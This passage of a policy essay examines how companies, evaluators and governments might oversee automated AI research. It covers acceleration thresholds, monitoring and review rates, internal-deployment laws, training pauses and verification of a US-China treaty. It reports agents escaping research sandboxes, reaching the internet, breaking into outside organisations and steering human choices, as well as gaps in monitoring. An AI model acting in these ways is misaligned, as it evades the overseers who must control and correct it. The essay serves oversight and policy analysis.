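Developers also use thresholds, which commit them in advance to act when a measurement reaches a certain level. One of Anthropic's concerns the speed of AI research. In its August report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company set the threshold at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". By the time it got there, Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything happening in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

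In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded in May that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up dangerously before AI fully automated it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public experience suggested that the model couldn't do the work.

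The conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it was bad, which will be a problem if the company uses the same argument for a stronger model. In a separate review in March, METR had accepted that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A laboratory may use an automated researcher long before releasing it, so there would be no such record.

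In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the new threshold, although it was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the report, in which Anthropic expressed more doubt and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

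In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra said in a comment quoted by Zvi that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed that threshold.

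These two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but it only helps if the company acts on it. On the day of METR's review, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. Rodriguez then reported that Anthropic, in a filing for its stock-market flotation, had acknowledged crossing the line, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. At that point the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

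This could have gone wrong without anyone lying. METR estimated the acceleration in October at between 1.3 and 3 times, so the threshold of two fell well inside the range of uncertainty. "Less than two" and "about two" were both accurate descriptions of 1.97, but only the first implied that Anthropic could wait. A better rule would require the company to act once it could no longer confidently rule out having crossed the threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to act in August by its own private account. The rule would cause more false alarms, but a false alarm would mean tightening security a few months early.

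Anthropic had also changed the threshold since its February report. Such a change can be justified, for example if the old measure missed the real danger. But a company that can reword a threshold when it gets close can avoid ever crossing it, so the company should publicly explain each revision and assess whether it has crossed the threshold under the old wording as well as the new.

### Small steps and full deferral

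The evidence a laboratory needs depends on what happens if it turns out to be wrong. If delegating a task brings a gain when it goes well and a loss when it doesn't, then on average it is worth doing when

chance of failure < gain / (gain + loss)

Suppose an agent's experiment saves a researcher one week, while a faulty experiment takes ten weeks to discover and repair. Delegation saves time on average if fewer than one experiment in eleven goes wrong, and about 33 clean, representative runs would be enough to show that. If a failure were as bad as losing a million weeks, the laboratory would need a failure rate below one in a million, and about three million clean runs to establish it. This calculation treats a catastrophe as a very large loss of time. Many people would reject that comparison and want a stricter standard.

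Delegating research to AI gradually keeps the potential loss small at each step. Anthropic's scale for AI involvement in research, which Business Today describes, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it without human involvement. The work that Anthropic says Claude leads is at AL4, and by August Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area. A laboratory could use this scale to require a separate safety case before each kind of work moved up a level, and move the work back down if problems appeared.

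Full deferral, which Carlsmith calls a hand-off, would leave AI systems to decide which research to do, whether the results are sound and which successor to build. People might still be able to switch the systems off, but they would have no independent way of knowing when to do so.

A laboratory has to be able to reduce how much it delegates in practice. The OpenAI researcher who made no progress with GPT-6 Astra could switch to another model and continue. If Astra had spent those days choosing training data for its successor, switching would not have removed the effects of its choices from the new model. A laboratory that wants delegation to stay reversible therefore has to record what each system influenced, keep older models, and employ people who can still do the work. Otherwise, a series of small delegations could add up to full deferral without anyone deciding on it.

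Those who favour deferral can reply that refusing is also risky, because safety research that waits for people may fall behind capabilities. If refusal carried a 20% chance of catastrophe and deferral a 10% chance, deferral would be the better choice, though a terrible one. The argument is valid, but nobody has a good estimate of either figure. The risk of refusing also depends on how fast the company and its competitors choose to move, so the company shouldn't treat that risk as fixed when deciding whether to defer.

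### Does anyone need a guarantee?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues, partly from theoretical computer science, that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable whether the system has a given alignment property on every input, meaning that no procedure can always give the right answer. For simpler neural networks a procedure exists, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time needed may grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. Testing can't settle the question either, because there are always inputs that nobody has tried.

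These results concern the worst case. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, but it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten will stop. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals may be achievable under restricted conditions. The short safety case above depends on such restrictions. If the agent's computer has no outside connection, nobody needs to predict everything the agent might try to send.

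Großmann's other arguments pose a bigger problem for a safety case. Human values conflict and change, and AI may itself change them, so a system that fits today's target could fail to fit a later one. Systems that are each aligned can also do harm together, so a safety case for one agent doesn't cover a thousand agents that can exchange messages. Großmann proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. That is a good reason to write down a claim, and what would refute it, before the experiments begin.

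MIRI, as Großmann quotes it, wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. If "solved" means a guarantee for every situation, and Großmann is right that this is unattainable, development would have to stop permanently. A lower standard might be achievable, but then MIRI would have to say how much risk it would accept and what evidence would show that the risk was that low.

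A laboratory doesn't need a guarantee to let an agent run experiments if the laboratory can find and undo the agent's mistakes. The impossibility results matter much more for full deferral, because the laboratory would be relying on the system in unanticipated situations, with no restrictions to make the problem easier. These results don't prove that such a system would fail, since a system can be aligned even if nobody can prove it. But people would have to accept the risk based on evidence gathered before they deferred, because afterwards they could no longer check new evidence themselves.

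## Who outside a company can see and check its research systems?

Most of the evidence people would need before relying on an automated researcher is inside the company that runs it. Developers often use an AI system within the company, which is called internal deployment, before they release it to the public, and sometimes they never release it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

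Unreleased models also tend to be the strongest. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only if unreleased models are included.

A research agent also has access that a customer's chatbot doesn't. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that these agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. A spy or criminal who took control of one could subtly influence future AI systems. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) add in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, that an agent with bad aims of its own would already have that access.

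Rules that apply when a company launches a product come too late to check its research systems. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of powerful models before release (PPC Land, 2026). But by the time a model is ready for release, it may already have helped to build its successor.

Reviews before release also have limits. In six hours of expert work, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every harmful hacking request it tried. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but no law required it to wait for the institute to test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't test that version properly before OpenAI released it.

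### What an outsider would need to know

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) urges governments to consider making companies report standard figures on automated research. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, so senior people at two of the companies that would have to report are open to the idea. The table draws on the paper's list and on the one by Pistillo and colleagues.

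| What an outsider needs to know | What companies publish now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research AI does | Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26%; OpenAI's count of 5.7 agent workdays per human workday | A common measure, broken down by task and project |
| How much computing power agents can use as they choose | No systematic figures | Almost everything |
| What has gone wrong | Accounts of some incidents | A complete record |
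| What unreleased models can do | Occasional results, such as those Anthropic let METR publish | Regular results for models in internal use |
| How well people check the agents | Counts of flagged and reviewed work | The share of faults that people miss |
| Which decisions only people may make | No full list, though Anthropic is considering some rules | A list, and a record of breaches |

Public benchmarks can't fill these gaps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, or whether automation is speeding up capabilities more than safety.

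Even an accurate average can hide the most important cases. Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 20 of the 100 tasks. The company would report 20% whether AI led two tasks in every project or all ten tasks in two projects, but in the second case those two projects would be close to running by themselves. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each type of task separately and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

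Computing power determines how much an agent can do with its freedom. An agent that may only make existing code run faster can do far less harm than one that may start large experiments and training runs without asking. Chan, Winter and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, which would help researchers estimate *r*, the number that determines whether automated research would keep accelerating. Existing estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Values above 1 imply continued acceleration, but these estimates rest on limited data.

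Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that people see roughly one in every one to two million records on the company's main internal platform. Reading so few might be enough if the monitors reliably picked the worst 50, but Anthropic says it hasn't extensively tested the steps between a flag and a human decision.

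A company could test its checks on AI agents' research by planting faults in the agents' work, as American airport security does when it projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Suppose it plants 200 faults. Its monitors flag 180, automatic filtering passes 90 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 72. The company could truthfully say that its monitors catch 90% of faults, although the whole process catches only 36%.

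How quickly people respond to flags also matters. In September, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a larger incident produced 5,000 serious flags, reviewers who read 50 a week would need almost two years to get through them. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but a government could use a growing delay as a warning that people were losing track of what the systems were doing.

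Human approval of a decision may also provide little assurance. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They suggest giving managers some deliberately bad proposals from AI agents and reporting how many the managers reject.

Companies can fairly object that publishing some of these figures would help their competitors. A detailed breakdown of computing power, for example, might reveal which kind of research is working. A company could instead give the full figures to a government in confidence and publish a shorter version. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, a US government standards centre, to decide quickly what companies should report, and they want independent assessors to check the answers. The think tank IFP also wants Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, which would help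 when a company leaves something out of its official figures.

### Which laws reach systems used only inside a company?

Chan, Winter and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which figures companies must report. Two months later, Pistillo and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about existing and proposed laws.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and the Act exempts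 research and development before that point. A model used only inside the company that built it may therefore be exempt, although lawyers could argue about whether an agent that does a company's daily work is still under development.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of the Act. According to Fortune (2026), it calls for developers of these high-risk models to give outside evaluators free access for testing. Companies that sign also agree to send safety reports to the EU's AI Office. This testing and reporting could reveal a lot about a model being prepared for release, but much less about how the company uses AI to run its research.

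California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers companies' internal use of their models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety plan. The plan must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

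SB 53 lets each company decide how to measure the risk, so a summary could satisfy the law without revealing how much computing power the agents control. Pistillo and colleagues report that a California state agency has recommended requiring companies to disclose how far they have automated each kind of research, as Anthropic has partly done voluntarily.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to write safety plans. The terms announced in December 2025 set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues count the act among the laws that cover internal research inadequately or whose reporting duties are too vague.

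Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, will make frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million commission these audits and publish summaries of them. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, about two months before OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. These compliance audits test whether a company has followed its rules. If those rules don't mention AI agents approving their own experiments, an auditor may have nothing to test on that point.

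The $500 million revenue thresholds in California and Illinois address the objection that audits would burden small firms. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's internal systems are. A well-funded company that kept its best models to itself and sold very little could fall below the threshold while running some of the world's most capable research agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues would instead impose the strictest duties on companies whose systems are best at AI research, or exceed some set level of ability. To tell whether that rule applied, a regulator would first have to know how capable a company's unreleased systems were. A short confidential report from every company with very large amounts of computing power could provide that information without the expense of a full audit.

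The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of what happens inside companies than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its commitments as internal controls, audits and oversight by the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. In it, the companies promise to monitor models "during training and deployment", so the accord applies before a launch. An internal team and then an outside auditor are supposed to check that the controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the board.

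Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a method that suit it. The signatories do promise to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they accept that turning the commitments into law may make sense.

### How an embedded evaluator would work

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models. An embedded evaluator would work inside an AI company, much as American nuclear inspectors work at power stations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as the company's first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff are to have access "comparable to an employee's", which would let them watch models in training, follow decisions about how to use them and question the people involved. OpenAI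 has promised similar arrangements.

Anthropic itself chose Accenture as its evaluator, and can add or choose others. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture appears to fail the second condition, because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A harsh evaluation could put that business at risk, though this doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient.

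Nonprofits that refuse the companies' money also face doubts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by choosing the evaluator or using its own staff. Chan, Winter and colleagues point to the US agencies that supervise nuclear plants and national banks as models.

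Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. A shared fund would help only if the companies paying into it couldn't withhold money from an evaluator they disliked.

Money alone won't get outside evaluators enough skilled people. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. Evaluators who recruit from those companies will get people who understand the systems, but some of those recruits will be judging former colleagues or hoping to return. The commentary supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, partly because it would create steady demand for independent auditors. More demand should attract more people to the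 profession, but if companies choose their own auditors, lenient auditors could get more of the work.

Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see. Without them, a company can narrow an investigation after it has begun. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues note that this check was dropped midway. A contract or law could prevent this by listing in advance the records, systems and staff that an evaluator can consult.

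Companies reasonably worry about security, because every extra person with an employee's access could leak a secret or lose a password. They can limit the danger by having evaluators work on company computers that record what they open and don't let them copy a model. Evaluators can still find out how many planted faults the reviewers missed under these restrictions.

Security rules can also discourage staff from talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals,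 evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them. Clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both employees and the company's secrets.

Tom's Guide reports that companies still have considerable control over what evaluators can investigate and tell the public. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how much that control can matter, even when the evaluator is free to reach its own conclusions. A fairer arrangement would always let the evaluator publish its overall judgement and a list of what it couldn't check. The company could ask to remove details that would help competitors or attackers, but a regulator would see the full version and settle disagreements. The public would still have to trust someone else's judgement about the hidden parts, but a regulator would have reviewed them as well as the company and the evaluator it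 invited.

**The power to stop work.** Anthropic describes evaluators who observe, verify and report, and says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Under the White House accord, an auditor who found a serious fault would report it to a committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure it gets fixed. The board could still decide that it didn't need to stop a profitable project.

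Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent tests before a company uses a model internally. The company then couldn't use a new model to work on its successor until the evaluator had finished. Evaluators would be under heavy pressure to finish quickly, especially if a competitor's evaluator had already approved a similar model. Two bills in Congress would instead give emergency powers to government officials, the FRONTIER Act to the Secretary of Commerce and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

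An official can use such a power only after learning that something is wrong. California's quarterly summaries would come too late to stop an agent that does its damage in two and a half hours. An embedded evaluator could warn the official the same day, if the evaluator didn't need the company's permission to do so.

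## Who decides how fast automated research may go?

An official with emergency powers can stop a project that has gone wrong, but somebody also has to decide how fast research should go when there is no visible problem. For now, each company decides for itself. A company that slows down gains time to study its models and tighten its security, but it may lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

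### What a lead can buy

A lead is time that a company can spend on safety before a competitor catches up. Suppose we measure it as the number of months the nearest competitor would need, at its present pace, to get to where the leader is today. If we call that pace 1, then

months until the competitor catches up = lead / (competitor's pace − leader's pace)

A company with a six-month lead over a competitor could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year before the competitor caught up. If the competitor automated its research and doubled its pace, the company could stop for only three months or work at half speed for four.

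Theft could end a company's lead overnight. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model without paying to train it. A thief who copied the company's research secrets, such as a better training method, could also build the model's successors. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* warns that the company might not know about the theft, in which case it might slow down because of a lead it no longer had.

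In his interview with Patel, Christiano says companies should pause algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in their methods, until they can protect their weights and their secrets. He argues that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while AI is improving rapidly, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Such a pause would set the leader back less than it seems to. If a competitor can steal every discovery, more discoveries don't lengthen the lead, and both sides reach dangerous systems sooner. But competitors that don't steal would still catch up during the pause. The argument for pausing is therefore stronger if the American companies pause together than if one pauses alone.

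### The pauses of 2026

On 20 July, after finding that agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on and later restored it with restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

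On 7 August, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, so OpenAI began moving work on that model into more secure environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later.

The restrictions on Astra hardly reduced the company's total use of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while other models got 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. The restriction may still have been worthwhile if Astra was the main danger, but it did little to limit the company's research as a whole.

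OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff should pause an individual run if they get a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The next month, staff took far longer than 30 minutes to stop the agent that had reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

During that pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI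 told the two reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic also stopped some of its work. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In a post at the end of August, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

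These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept delays for safety. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But OpenAI's two pauses followed security failures and lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when its fixes were good enough. The pauses don't show what a company would do if stopping meant permanently losing its lead.

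Anthropic had already addressed that question in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since a pause by one company might only hand the lead to another. But if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become.

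### The case for slowing down

Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He would then make those standards compulsory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He also signed a July open letter asking the US government to pace AI development.

Pachocki's position shows why he wants outside rules. He doubts that researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term. Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on his essay, concludes that he is ultimately counting on "automated alignment researchers". If so, OpenAI hopes these researchers will help make their own development safe, but it has to build them before they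 can help.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, but the other two require competitors or governments to agree.

Christiano would slow AI development immediately. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could. He told Patel that superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace, and that the risk of a takeover in that time is closer to 10% than 1%. He stresses that these numbers are subjective, because there is no good model or set of similar past events to base them on.

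His case for acting now doesn't depend on the exact figures. Companies will need good security and reliable ways to notice danger before they can safely stop at a critical moment, and building these takes time. If they wait until a model is clearly dangerous, they may have noticed too late, or they may be unable to stop without someone stealing the model. A company that slows down now and turns out to be wrong loses some months of progress.

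MIRI goes further and wants a complete halt until alignment is solved. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI.

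A long pause may harm alignment research. Pachocki points out that past advances in alignment have usually come with advances in AI generally. For example, developers could monitor a model's chain of thought only once they had models that reasoned in text. During a long pause, researchers would have to test their ideas on existing models, and some faults may appear only in stronger ones. This is an objection to a permanent stop or one lasting many years, but it has much less force against a pause of a few months, because researchers are still a long way from understanding the models they already have.

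### The case against an industry-wide slowdown

At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the term his administration uses for AI generally. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said people had to watch it. In September he had explained his reluctance to add new guardrails by saying he wanted to preserve America's lead.

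Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a different reason in September. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its models over safety and security concerns. A common rule would add little if every company delayed its dangerous models, but a careless company has no obligation to follow Meta's example. A company that delays a release can also still use the model internally to build the next one.

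US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues from national security. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thinks a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. He thinks only a short time is left to use the best available models to secure critical systems.

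He doesn't accept that this justifies racing ahead whatever the risks. The defence he has in mind requires AI that is aligned as well as powerful. A company that asked an unreliable agent to protect a power grid would be giving that agent access to the grid. A more powerful model is also more dangerous if someone steals it.

A company can pause training without giving up defensive work, because defenders can do a lot with the models they already have. While OpenAI's training was paused in September, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Stronger models would still find flaws that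 these agents missed.

### How could rival states check an agreement?

If two governments agreed to slow down, each would want proof that the other was doing so. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of MIRI discussed whether chip tracking, limits on the size of training runs and inspections of data centres could support an agreement between the United States and China.

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in California's law. If a good chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a run of that size would take 100,000 chips about 29 days.

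Inspectors would first have to know how many chips each country had. Since only a few factories make the most advanced ones, inspectors could compare the factories' records with the serial numbers of the chips in declared data centres. If the factories had made a million chips and inspectors found 950,000, the missing 50,000 could complete the forbidden run in 58 days. Some of the missing chips might be broken, but a treaty that tolerated a 5% gap would give countries a chance to cheat.

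China's efforts to make its own chips would complicate the count. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy with an American licence, and is probably many years behind in making its own. Chips made in China wouldn't appear in American sales records, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. They would also have to find out who was using each chip, because a company can rent computing power in another country.

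The next step would be to look for undeclared data centres. 100,000 chips and their cooling would probably use more than 100 megawatts of electricity, and satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment. A government could spread the chips over many small sites, but it would then need fast connections between them, and training would be harder to organise.

Inspectors in a declared data centre would have to distinguish training from other uses. In a typical training run, thousands of chips work on one model and repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. When a model serves customers, its weights don't change and many copies can work separately. Inspectors could measure the traffic between chips. They could also make the operator keep sealed records of its work, then repeat a randomly chosen part and check whether the results match. Reinforcement learning makes this harder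 because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use, and updates its weights only between batches of attempts.

Inspectors would also have to visit often. If they came every 60 days, a government could start and finish a 29-day run between two visits. Continuous monitoring would close that gap, but each side would worry that the other was also using the monitoring equipment to steal its secrets.

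### Why research is harder to verify than training

Automated research doesn't need to look like a large training run. In Anthropic's August study, an agent could test an idea in half an hour on one processor. From outside a data centre, thousands of agents searching for a better training method might look just like thousands of agents writing software for customers. Satellites wouldn't detect the result either, because it could be a few pages of text.

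Better methods would also weaken a limit on the size of training runs. Suppose researchers repeatedly find ways to halve the number of calculations needed to train an equally capable model. The table shows how many calculations it would take to match a model that originally needed 10²⁶.

| Number of halvings | Calculations needed | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
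| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 12,500 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | about 1,560 |
| 9 | 2.0 × 10²³ | about 195 |

After three halvings, a country could train the model well within the limit, and after nine, it could hide the necessary chips in an ordinary office building. If halvings came once a year, inspectors would have nine years to adapt before that point, but only three if automated research tripled the pace. The parties could lower the treaty's limit over time, but they would have to know how good each other's secret methods had become, and a very low limit would also restrict a lot of harmless work.

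There is less reason for pessimism if Pachocki is right that people largely discover new algorithms while scaling up, and that important ones tend to go with access to computing power. A limit on a country's total number of chips would then also slow its search for better methods. But automated researchers could weaken the connection between computing power and new algorithms if they learned more from each small experiment than people do.

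A treaty could instead limit the computing power that agents use for AI research, and let inspectors read the agents' records to see what they were working on. This would check the relevant activity, but each government would have to admit foreign inspectors to the laboratories whose secrets it most wanted to protect. Governments could inspect their own companies and exchange only the conclusions, but then each would have to trust the others' inspectors.

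### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had set up a dialogue on AI, promised each other a channel for reporting incidents, and reached a spoken understanding about military AI. None of these steps limits how fast companies in either country may develop AI.

The United States and China decided to start new talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

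Trump and Xi Jinping formally announced the dialogue and the incident channel when they met in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which does not commit either country to slowing down.

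On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Common tests could eventually help governments agree on pace, since any agreement would need a shared way to decide which models are dangerous. But testing before release would come too late for a model that was already doing research.

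Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi nevertheless met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement.

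VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which operations would count as major. The understanding also leaves each country free to use AI agents to develop better weapons or better AI.

The governments scheduled a second round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. As of mid-November, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreement on what follows an alert, Beijing could react in opposite ways to a report from Washington that an American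 company had lost control of its agents and stopped training. It might tell its own companies to be more careful, or it might see a chance to catch up.

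## Who may give orders to a reliable automated researcher?

Even if an automated researcher reliably follows instructions, reports its results honestly and holds nothing back, somebody still gives the instructions. The more capable and obedient the system is, the more that person can do without anyone else's agreement.

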